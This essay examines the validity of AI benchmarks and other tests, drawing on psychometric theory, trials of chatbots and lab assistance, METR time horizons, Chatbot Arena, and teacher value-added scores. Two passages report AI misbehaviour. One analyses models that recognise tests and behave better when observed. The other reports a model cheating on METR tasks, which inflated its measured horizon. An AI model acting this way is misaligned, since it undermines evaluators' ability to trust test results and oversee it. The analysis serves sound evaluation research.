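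Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the program's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

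The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows how much of the costs and illness the patients above each algorithm's 97th percentile accounted for:

| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
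| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy could have defended predicting any of the three outcomes, but the choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. An experimental version that predicted a mix of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

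Health is a better criterion than cost for this program, but the program is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and some very ill people might gain little from extra appointments. Measuring benefit would take an experiment. The count of chronic conditions also includes only diagnosed conditions, and people with poor access to doctors are less likely to be diagnosed, so the real difference in illness may be larger than one condition.

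### Medical advice from a chatbot

Evaluators can rarely compare benchmark scores with real outcomes for dozens of AI models. Some researchers have instead run randomized trials to test whether models with high scores help the people who use them, as people often infer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine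 or a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

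In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, people often failed to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

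The models could name relevant conditions by themselves, but people using them did worse. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any one condition matched. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to be right. The models alone chose the wrong course of action nearly half the time, so better communication between people and models would have solved only part of that problem.

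Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical licensing questions from the MedQA benchmark that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. A model's accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. That gap is hard to dismiss, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one answer changes the score by 17 percentage points. Three models are also too few to show whether people do better with a model that scores higher on MedQA.

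Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, predicted real people's results poorly. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results for each scenario were only weakly related to people's choices of what to do, and not at all to the conditions people named. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

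The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now about two years old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, and the trial didn't test how well people do with them. It does show that a model can score nearly perfectly on its own without benefiting its users.

### Novices in a laboratory

Some benchmarks are meant to detect dangerous capabilities. High scores on biology benchmarks have raised the concern that AI could help untrained people do laboratory work that could be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 worked with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had chosen the models for their biology scores, and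 the models' safety classifiers were off. The main outcome was whether participants completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, three tasks that model the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

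There were signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of those without it. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned analyses, so it is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a result.

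It is hard to tell how much of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results comes from the benchmarks. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, and the questions don't test hands-on work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a flask. The models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning.

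The other possible explanation is that the novices used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, which seems to count against this explanation, but people may ask more questions because they are struggling. A third group of novices, given prompts by a specialist, would help separate the two explanations. If that group did much better, it would mean that the models can provide the needed information but novices fail to get it.

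Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial, which ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. A safety decision about a current model would need a larger trial with current models.

### Experienced developers at work

The best-known trial of AI in professional work comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

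The criterion was the time a developer took to finish a task. Earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can raise both without more work getting done, since it may write longer code and developers may split one change into several. Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoids this problem. However, the developers reported their own times, a weakness that screen recordings only partly remedy.

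Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. A company that validated a coding benchmark against its developers' impressions could therefore wrongly conclude that AI was speeding up their work.

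Coding benchmarks may still measure coding ability despite the slowdown. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and graded automatically, while these developers worked on large projects with high standards, where a program that runs may still need changes before a maintainer accepts it. The developers also knew the code very well, so AI had less to contribute. They could ignore AI when they thought it wouldn't help, so part of the failure was that they misjudged when to use it.

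METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse.

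The formula for range restriction can't correct these estimates because it applies to selection on a test score, and here people selected tasks by how much they expected AI to help, which is close to the outcome itself. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That is plausible given the direction of the selection, but both intervals are consistent with no effect. The 2025 slowdown is also no longer a good estimate for current tools.

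### Tests that a model can recognize

Safety tests are also used to make predictions. A developer who finds that a model gives dangerous advice in 0.3% of test conversations wants to know how often it will do so after release. To test the prediction, the developer can record an estimate before release, then have the same graders look for the same failures in a random sample of real conversations. If the two rates differ, the test conversations may have been unrepresentative, or users may have caused failures in ways the testers hadn't anticipated.

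Rare failures make it difficult to compare test results with results in actual use. If 10,000 test conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 300 failures daily.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can also weaken the prediction, but only if it changes how the model behaves. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the test measures its behavior under observation. Assessors faced the same problem with the new teachers who knew the dates of their classroom visits in advance and rehearsed for them.

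Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A never recognizes tests and misbehaves in 1% of conversations, both on tests and in real use. Model B recognizes 90% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 3% of the rest. B then misbehaves in 0.3% of test conversations, less than a third of A's rate. In real use, B rarely classifies a conversation as a test, so it misbehaves about three times as often as A. A relation between test scores and real-world behavior that held for earlier models can also stop holding if later ones get better at recognizing tests.

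Evaluators can't rely on asking the model how it would behave, because its answers may not match its actions, a problem that also affects personality questionnaires. They can compare its behavior in conversations where its written reasoning mentions a test with its behavior in those where it doesn't, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The conversations that look like tests may also contain the most extreme requests, which could explain any difference in behavior. A better experiment gives the model two versions of the same request, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a fictional company name, and one with realistic details. If the model behaves worse in the realistic version, the ordinary test results are probably too optimistic. If it behaves the same in both, evaluators still can't be sure that it believed the realistic version was real.

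## Do the scores behave as theory says they should?

No single outcome settles whether a measure of a construct such as anxiety or reasoning is right. But we still expect anxious people to sleep worse than others, and models to make more mistakes as problems take more steps. Hypothesis validity is the degree to which an instrument's scores support substantively interesting hypotheses like these about the construct.

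Social scientists have shown that people with lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, so Jacobs and Wallach would expect a measure of status to show the same relation. Wallach and colleagues refer to "known" hypotheses instead of interesting ones. This matters because scores that agree with a hypothesis count in the instrument's favor if other evidence already supports it, but if nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, it and the instrument could both be wrong.

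### The border with predictive validity

It isn't always clear whether a study tests hypothesis validity or predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach give the example that people with higher socioeconomic status are more likely to appear in the *New York Times*. This could be an interesting hypothesis about status or just an outcome that status should help to predict. Some authors therefore merge the two kinds of validity, and the calculation can be identical for both.

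Someone who wants to forecast an outcome hopes for the strongest possible relation between the scores and that outcome, while someone testing a hypothesis looks for the relation the theory implies, which may be modest. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes toward the church on which church members and people who didn't attend scored differently. Finding no difference would have been a serious problem for the scale, but perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some members are lukewarm and some people who don't attend like the church. Similarly, they would distrust an intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age among elementary school children, although it would predict age very well.

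### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that gives a construct its meaning. Some of the laws connect a construct to things people can observe, and others connect it to other constructs. A simple theory of anxiety might be that threats raise anxiety and anxiety makes people sweat. If this theory is true and a test measures anxiety, threats should raise its scores, and people with high scores should sweat more. At least some of the laws have to involve observable things, or no result could count against the theory.

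Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the psychopathic deviate scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Its developers derived the scale from psychiatric patients diagnosed with an "asocial and amoral" personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible. Nobody would define the trait by any of these groups, but Cronbach and Meehl say that clinicians who knew the scale could easily have guessed all these results, which supports both the scale and the clinicians' rough theory of what it measures.

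Successful predictions about very different groups are stronger evidence than the same number about similar groups, because a rival explanation has to account for results from all the different groups. The hunters' results add little by themselves, because MMPI experts asked to predict them named this scale, a second scale or both, so more than one result would have confirmed their expectations.

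Jacobs and Wallach also draw on political science. In *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010) applied a topic model to more than 118,000 US Senate speeches from 1997 to 2004. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and researchers then decide what each group is about. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) report that researchers checked these early models by reading the speeches, comparing the topics with outside events and other measures, and testing whether the topics were useful for examining interesting hypotheses. In a related study of press releases, senators wrote more about the issues of the committees they chaired, as one would expect.

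Such checks take a lot of work, and many researchers don't report any. Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between 2018 and early 2021. Nineteen printed lists of words from the topics, but only five reported a check designed to test the meaning of their own topics. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

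### Experts and skilled non-experts

The church study used a known-groups design, which compares groups that should differ on the construct. The developers of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also used this design. They wanted questions that require expertise and that people can't easily answer by searching the web, so experts in the relevant field should do much better than equally skilled people from other fields.

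Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) report in *GPQA* that experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite averaging more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25% on average. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. The comparison is informative because both groups were highly educated, whereas a gap between experts and the general public could have come from practice with difficult exams.

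These scores show how well the questions separated two groups of people in 2023, but they are less useful as a passing mark for AI. Leading models have since exceeded the experts' score, though a model may not need the same skills as a person to pass, as is also true of law examinations.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Researchers can also test whether scores change as expected when tasks get harder or when time passes. METR's time horizon depends on both kinds of change. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR collects tasks of different lengths, records whether a model completes them, and fits the curve

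*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 0.5.

A model with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the model for four hours of work. It also doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

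The data support the hypothesis that longer tasks are harder for models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's Kwa, West and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time humans took explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success across tasks. The time horizon depends on this relation, because if success didn't change with task length, there would be no meaningful length at which a model succeeds half the time. But length may not be what makes the tasks harder. The shortest tasks came from a separate collection, and long tasks may also require more knowledge or more complicated tools.

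The hypothesis that newer models have longer horizons also has strong support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with this sixtyfold increase.

Claims about jobs need more assumptions. Concluding that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace an employee for two days means assuming that the job resembles METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, and that METR's scoring would catch the faults an employer cares about. It also means assuming that METR's human times apply to the employee, though people who are new to a task often need longer than someone who has worked on the project for years.

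### Where the long tasks run out

METR has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 it described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set. When a model's horizon is longer than the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If a model completes 70% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 43 hours when *β* is 0.6 and about 113 hours when *β* is 0.3. Determining which estimate is right would require much longer tasks.

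Another weakness is that METR has to estimate some of the human times instead of timing people. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate would be correct. If only the longest tasks had inflated times, the best models' horizons would be too long and growth would look faster than it was.

Cheating had an even larger effect on METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks and passes 14, five of them by cheating. With *β* at 0.6, its horizon is about 13 hours if the five count as failures, 26 hours if the evaluator excludes them and 43 hours if they count as successes. The spread can be even wider when rescoring also changes the slope of the curve.

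Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a claim about what the model will do when someone gives it a task. Excluding attempts that involved cheating assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. METR doesn't consider the June figures robust, and they appear to be its latest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Sol's could be slightly shorter than that or more than 20 times as long, so we can't tell from this result whether horizons kept growing.

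### Changing the construct on purpose

Cronbach and Meehl consider an experimental intervention more powerful than testing people again later. They cite the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but not on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore a better measure of planning. His argument depends on the theory that the surgery damaged planning and not something else the maze requires, such as patience.

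Researchers can also test scores by changing something that should not affect the construct. For example, they can ask one group to answer a personality questionnaire truthfully and another to answer it as if trying to impress an employer. A large difference in scores would limit how far researchers could interpret them as a sign of typical behavior.

Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, explain that a rise in scores after coaching can count for or against a test. If the coaching also improves a pupil's intellectual work in school, the higher score reflects a real improvement. If schoolwork doesn't improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

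AI developers can run experiments that would be impossible or unethical with people, such as training copies of one model on different material. Stanford AIMS Lab treats changes to the training data, the objective or later fine-tuning as ways to test whether a construct produces the scores. In the ideal experiment, a developer would improve only the model's reasoning, and scores on a valid reasoning test would rise.

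The lab acknowledges that such clean interventions are rare. Extra training on mathematical proofs may teach facts or a neater answer format as well as reasoning, and the training material may include problems from the test.

A control group helps isolate the effect of the training content. Suppose a model scores 40 on a reasoning test. One copy scores 55 after training on proofs, and another scores 50 after training on the same number of history questions with the same answer format. Only five of the first copy's 15 extra points are specific to the proofs, and some of those five could come from familiar problems. The developer can apply Gulliksen's distinction by checking whether the first copy also reasons better on unrelated tasks.

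### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study didn't test the hypothesis properly. The third includes false auxiliary assumptions, the practical assumptions that connect a theory to the data.

Wallach and colleagues use the hypothesis that text demeaning social groups is a common source of user complaints. If their measure of demeaning text doesn't support this, the measure may be missing much of that text. The hypothesis could also be wrong, or users may be upset but unable to find the complaint form. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the check with a second instrument that uses the same definition, such as a classifier trained to find the same patterns of language. If the classifier's scores support the hypothesis, the first instrument is probably at fault.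 If they don't, the definition may be wrong, but so may the hypothesis or the complaint data. The classifier could also share the first instrument's errors if its developers trained it on the same annotations.

When a prediction fails, how much to doubt the test, the theory or the study depends on how well other evidence supports each one. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident in the test, 90% in the theory and 90% in the study, and these judgments are independent. Suppose also that the prediction is certain to succeed if all three are sound, and has the same chance of failing whenever at least one isn't. After a failure, the evaluator's confidence should drop to 43% for the test and to 72% each for the theory and the study. If confidence in the theory had started at 60%, it would fall to 30%, while confidence in the test would fall to 65%.

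A well-supported test can remain credible after a surprising result. The Binet intelligence scale first gained acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl thought the evidence for intelligence tests was strong enough to judge teachers' opinions against the scores instead. If three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for explanations other than a faulty test, such as poor study skills or something that distorted the teachers' judgment. But a developer who blames the theory after every failed prediction will never discover a bad test. Cronbach and Meehl say this leads to "delusion" unless the developer continues the research with a better theory.

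Exceptions to a prediction can also show what an instrument leaves out. If researchers use income to measure socioeconomic status, some students from wealthy families will appear to have low status yet be unusually healthy. Jacobs and Wallach point out that researchers could learn from these students that the measure should include wealth and education.

### Hypotheses chosen after the scores

Revising a theory after a failure is legitimate, but the data that suggested the revision can't also confirm it. Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data after any change to the theory or the scoring, because the new version may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample.

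Choosing a name for a topic can cause the same problem. Ying and colleagues describe a topic whose top words include "health", "care", "access" and "affordable", which could be about health care or reproductive rights. Suppose a researcher expects women in the Senate to talk more about reproductive rights. If the researcher chooses the label "reproductive rights" only after seeing that women use these words more, the hypothesis will look confirmed. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers make many such choices about labels and models.

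Selecting items can also guarantee the expected result. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, most of which both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Suppose experts and non-experts were equally able, and everyone had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. If an evaluator kept only the questions that both experts and at most one of three non-experts got right, the experts would score 100% on those questions and the non-experts would average 25%. To test whether the Diamond questions separate the groups, researchers would need answers from new experts and non-experts. The 65% and 34% come from the wider collection, so this selection affects them less.

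Estimates of how fast time horizons grow have a similar problem, because they depend on the start date. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, or nearly fourfold growth in a year, and 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth. An analyst who notices that growth has sped up and starts the trend line at that point will find a faster rate, so later models provide a better test. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth in a year. That supports faster growth than the long-term average but not the 89-day rate, although the comparison is rough because the January figures use the 50% horizon.

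For the next model, an evaluator could record the expected horizon and the rule for scoring cheating before running any tasks. An evaluator who chose the rule after testing Sol could have reported either a slight decline from Opus 4.6 or a very large increase.

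## What happens when the scores are used, and is that a question of validity?

A wrong score does little harm until someone acts on it. School districts have dismissed teachers over low scores, and AI companies can use leaderboard results to choose which version of a model to release. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using an instrument's scores, including effects on people who never took the test. Testing specialists have argued for decades about whether those effects are part of validity.

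### Does harm make a test invalid?

The psychologist Samuel Messick thought that what happens when scores are used is a question of validity. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, quotes his 1989 definition of validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support "inferences and actions based on test scores". To show why actions need their own evidence, Shepard gives the example of a school-readiness test meant to show which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. If low scorers later do badly at school, that supports the inference that they weren't ready, but it doesn't support making them wait, because they might have done just as badly a year later. Comparative studies found that the extra year brought no academic benefit and some emotional harm, but people didn't treat those studies as evidence about the test's validity.

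According to Jacobs and Wallach, Messick also argued that values shape how people define a construct, and that using the scores then changes that definition. If a district rewards teachers for test gains long enough, people may start to define good teaching as test gains.

In 1997, James Popham agreed that people should study the consequences of testing, but he objected to treating them as part of validity. For him, validity concerns whether an inference from a score is accurate, and a school can act foolishly on an accurate inference. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues took a stricter position in 2004. On their causal definition, validity depends on what produces the scores, so how a school later uses them does not affect it.

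The *Standards* of AERA, APA and NCME take a middle position. Harm counts against validity when it comes from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose a hiring test passes fewer people from one group. If the gap arises because the questions demand reading skills that the job doesn't need, it is evidence against the test's validity. A gap that arises because the groups differ in a skill the job does need may still be a serious problem for social policy, but it doesn't show that the test is invalid.

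Britain's Universal Credit system could count two monthly wages as one month's income and cut a claimant's benefits. This is a validity problem under all three views. Messick would count the hardship itself as evidence against validity. Borsboom would say the income figure was wrong even if nobody had lost money. Under the *Standards*, the hardship counts against validity because it came from payday dates, which are irrelevant to how much someone earns.

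The views differ when the measure is accurate. Suppose the readiness test correctly identifies the children who are least ready, but waiting a year harms them. Borsboom would still call the test valid, while Messick would deny that it is valid for deciding who should wait. Under the *Standards*, the harm would not count against the claim that the test measures readiness, but anyone who claims that using the test benefits children should provide evidence.

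Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is explicit. "These children are less ready" and "these children should wait" are different claims, and the harm refutes only the second. Shepard would begin by asking what a testing practice claims to do, because investigators who begin with what the scores mean typically never get to the consequences.

### How test gains become a teacher's rating

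Houston's school district claimed that its value-added scores would help put an effective teacher in every classroom. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how the district used them between 2011 and 2015. The software company SAS compared the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average for that grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error:

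teacher gain index = value-added score / standard error

An index of 2 or more meant a rating of "well above", an index below −2 meant "well below", and an index between −1 and 1 meant "no detectable difference".

The index shows how strong the evidence is that a teacher differs from the average, not how large the difference is. Suppose one teacher's students grow 3 points less than average, with a standard error of 1.4. The index is −2.1, or "well below". Another teacher's students grow 4 points less than average, but she has fewer of them and the standard error is 2.5. Her index is −1.6, which is only "below", even though her students grew less. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of exactly average teachers will get "well below" in any one year by chance.

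### From 6 to 96

Tim Clifford, the New York teacher whose score rose from the 6th percentile in 2008–09 to the 96th in 2009–10, described the experience in *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief* (Clifford, 2012). In both years he taught the same grade at the same school, with the same curriculum and many of the same lessons. In the second year he also got a 56 for a class he taught with a colleague, 40 points below his other score that year.

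Such a jump is less surprising given the margins of error, which could reach 35 points out of 100 for mathematics teachers and 53 for English teachers, according to The Nation's *NYC to Release Teachers’ ‘Value-Added’ Ratings*. If 53 is a 95% margin, the difference between two years' scores has a margin of about 75. The score of a teacher who hadn't changed would then move by 90 points or more roughly 2% of the time. This is a rough figure, because percentiles can't go below 0 or above 100, and many teachers had smaller margins. But the city had rated 12,000 teachers, so a few cases like Clifford's were likely.

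His case is therefore weaker evidence about the typical teacher than the margins are. With a margin of 53, a score of 50 is compatible with any position on the scale. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* made Clifford's case well known. In *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, Resch (2016), who had built value-added models himself and acknowledged their weaknesses, objected to the way the book singled them out. Noisy scores can still be useful for studying large groups of teachers, but it is much harder to defend using them to dismiss one teacher or publishing them beside teachers' names, as happened in New York.

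### What the Houston court decided

In 2012, Houston's school district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met this goal. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of those teachers left. The teachers' union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took other posts without termination proceedings.

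The union and several teachers sued in 2014. Education Week (2017) counts the case among more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed around the country at about the same time. SAS kept its formulas and software secret, and the district didn't check the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with much more access than a teacher would have. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but wouldn't recalculate an individual teacher's score. Correcting one score would have required the district to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's score too.

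The district asked the court to dismiss all the claims without a trial. On 4 May 2017, the District Court refused to dismiss one of them, the claim that the teachers had been denied procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to contest a decision. It compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those firings because the laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. Houston's teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly.

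The district won on the other claims. The court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, because the law lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' experts agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. It also rejected the arguments that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection.

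The court did not decide whether the scores were a valid measure of effective teaching. It used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method properly to the right data. A teacher could have had full access to the calculation, found no mistakes and still had a score that was a poor measure of her teaching.

The two sides settled the remaining claim before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union's national organization, the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge the scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

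Jacobs and Wallach cite research in which SAS's system consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor students, non-white students, English learners and students in special education. They consider it far more likely that this reflects social inequality than that better teachers avoid those schools. That is plausible, but the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right, and following teachers who change schools would help. If their scores tend to drop when they move to a poorer school and rise when they move to a richer one, the scores partly measure the school, and the harm from low scores counts against validity even under the *Standards*.

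### Once a score brings rewards

Using a test can also make it a worse measure. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has 100 topics, and teachers know which 40 the test usually covers. At first, students have mastered 60% of both the tested and the untested material. The school then starts paying bonuses for test scores, so teachers spend more time on the 40 tested topics. Mastery rises to 80% on those topics and falls to 50% on the rest. The test score goes up by 20 percentage points, while mastery of the whole curriculum rises only from 60% to 62%.

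This is called score inflation, and researchers can detect it by giving students a second test that nobody has prepared for. In a study that Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported in 1991, a large American school district had replaced its mathematics test. Third graders' results fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to later students, who scored about half a school year lower than earlier students had. Much of the recovery was therefore specific to the new test.

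Jacobs and Wallach report that value-added models have led to teaching to the test and to schools manipulating their scores. The Houston teachers alleged that the district also required supervisors to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the court found enough evidence to leave the question open. If supervisors did adjust their ratings, a high correlation between the ratings and the scores would show only that the supervisors had followed instructions, so it could no longer serve as convergent evidence.

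### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

AI companies have similar incentives. Chatbot Arena rates models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. On its scale, a 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

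They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. The highest of many scores is likely to be too high even when every version is equally good, because luck affects each score. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of *s*, the best of 10 identical models will on average be rated 1.5*s* too high, and the best of 27 about 2*s* too high.

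To see this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap. They should overlap for identical models, and they do, but a developer that can choose which score to publish will choose 1,069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so *s* was about 11, and the highest score from 27 such submissions would be about 21 points too high.

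The error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which implies an *s* of about 5. The two estimates are therefore compatible if Cohere's models had fewer votes. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less helpful because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

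The operators also object that the simulation combines luck with real differences between versions. They argue in *Feedback on Figure 7* that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that new votes after release remove the effect of luck. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the leaderboard's current policy, still allows companies to test several versions and see the results privately. The score of a model tested this way counts as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

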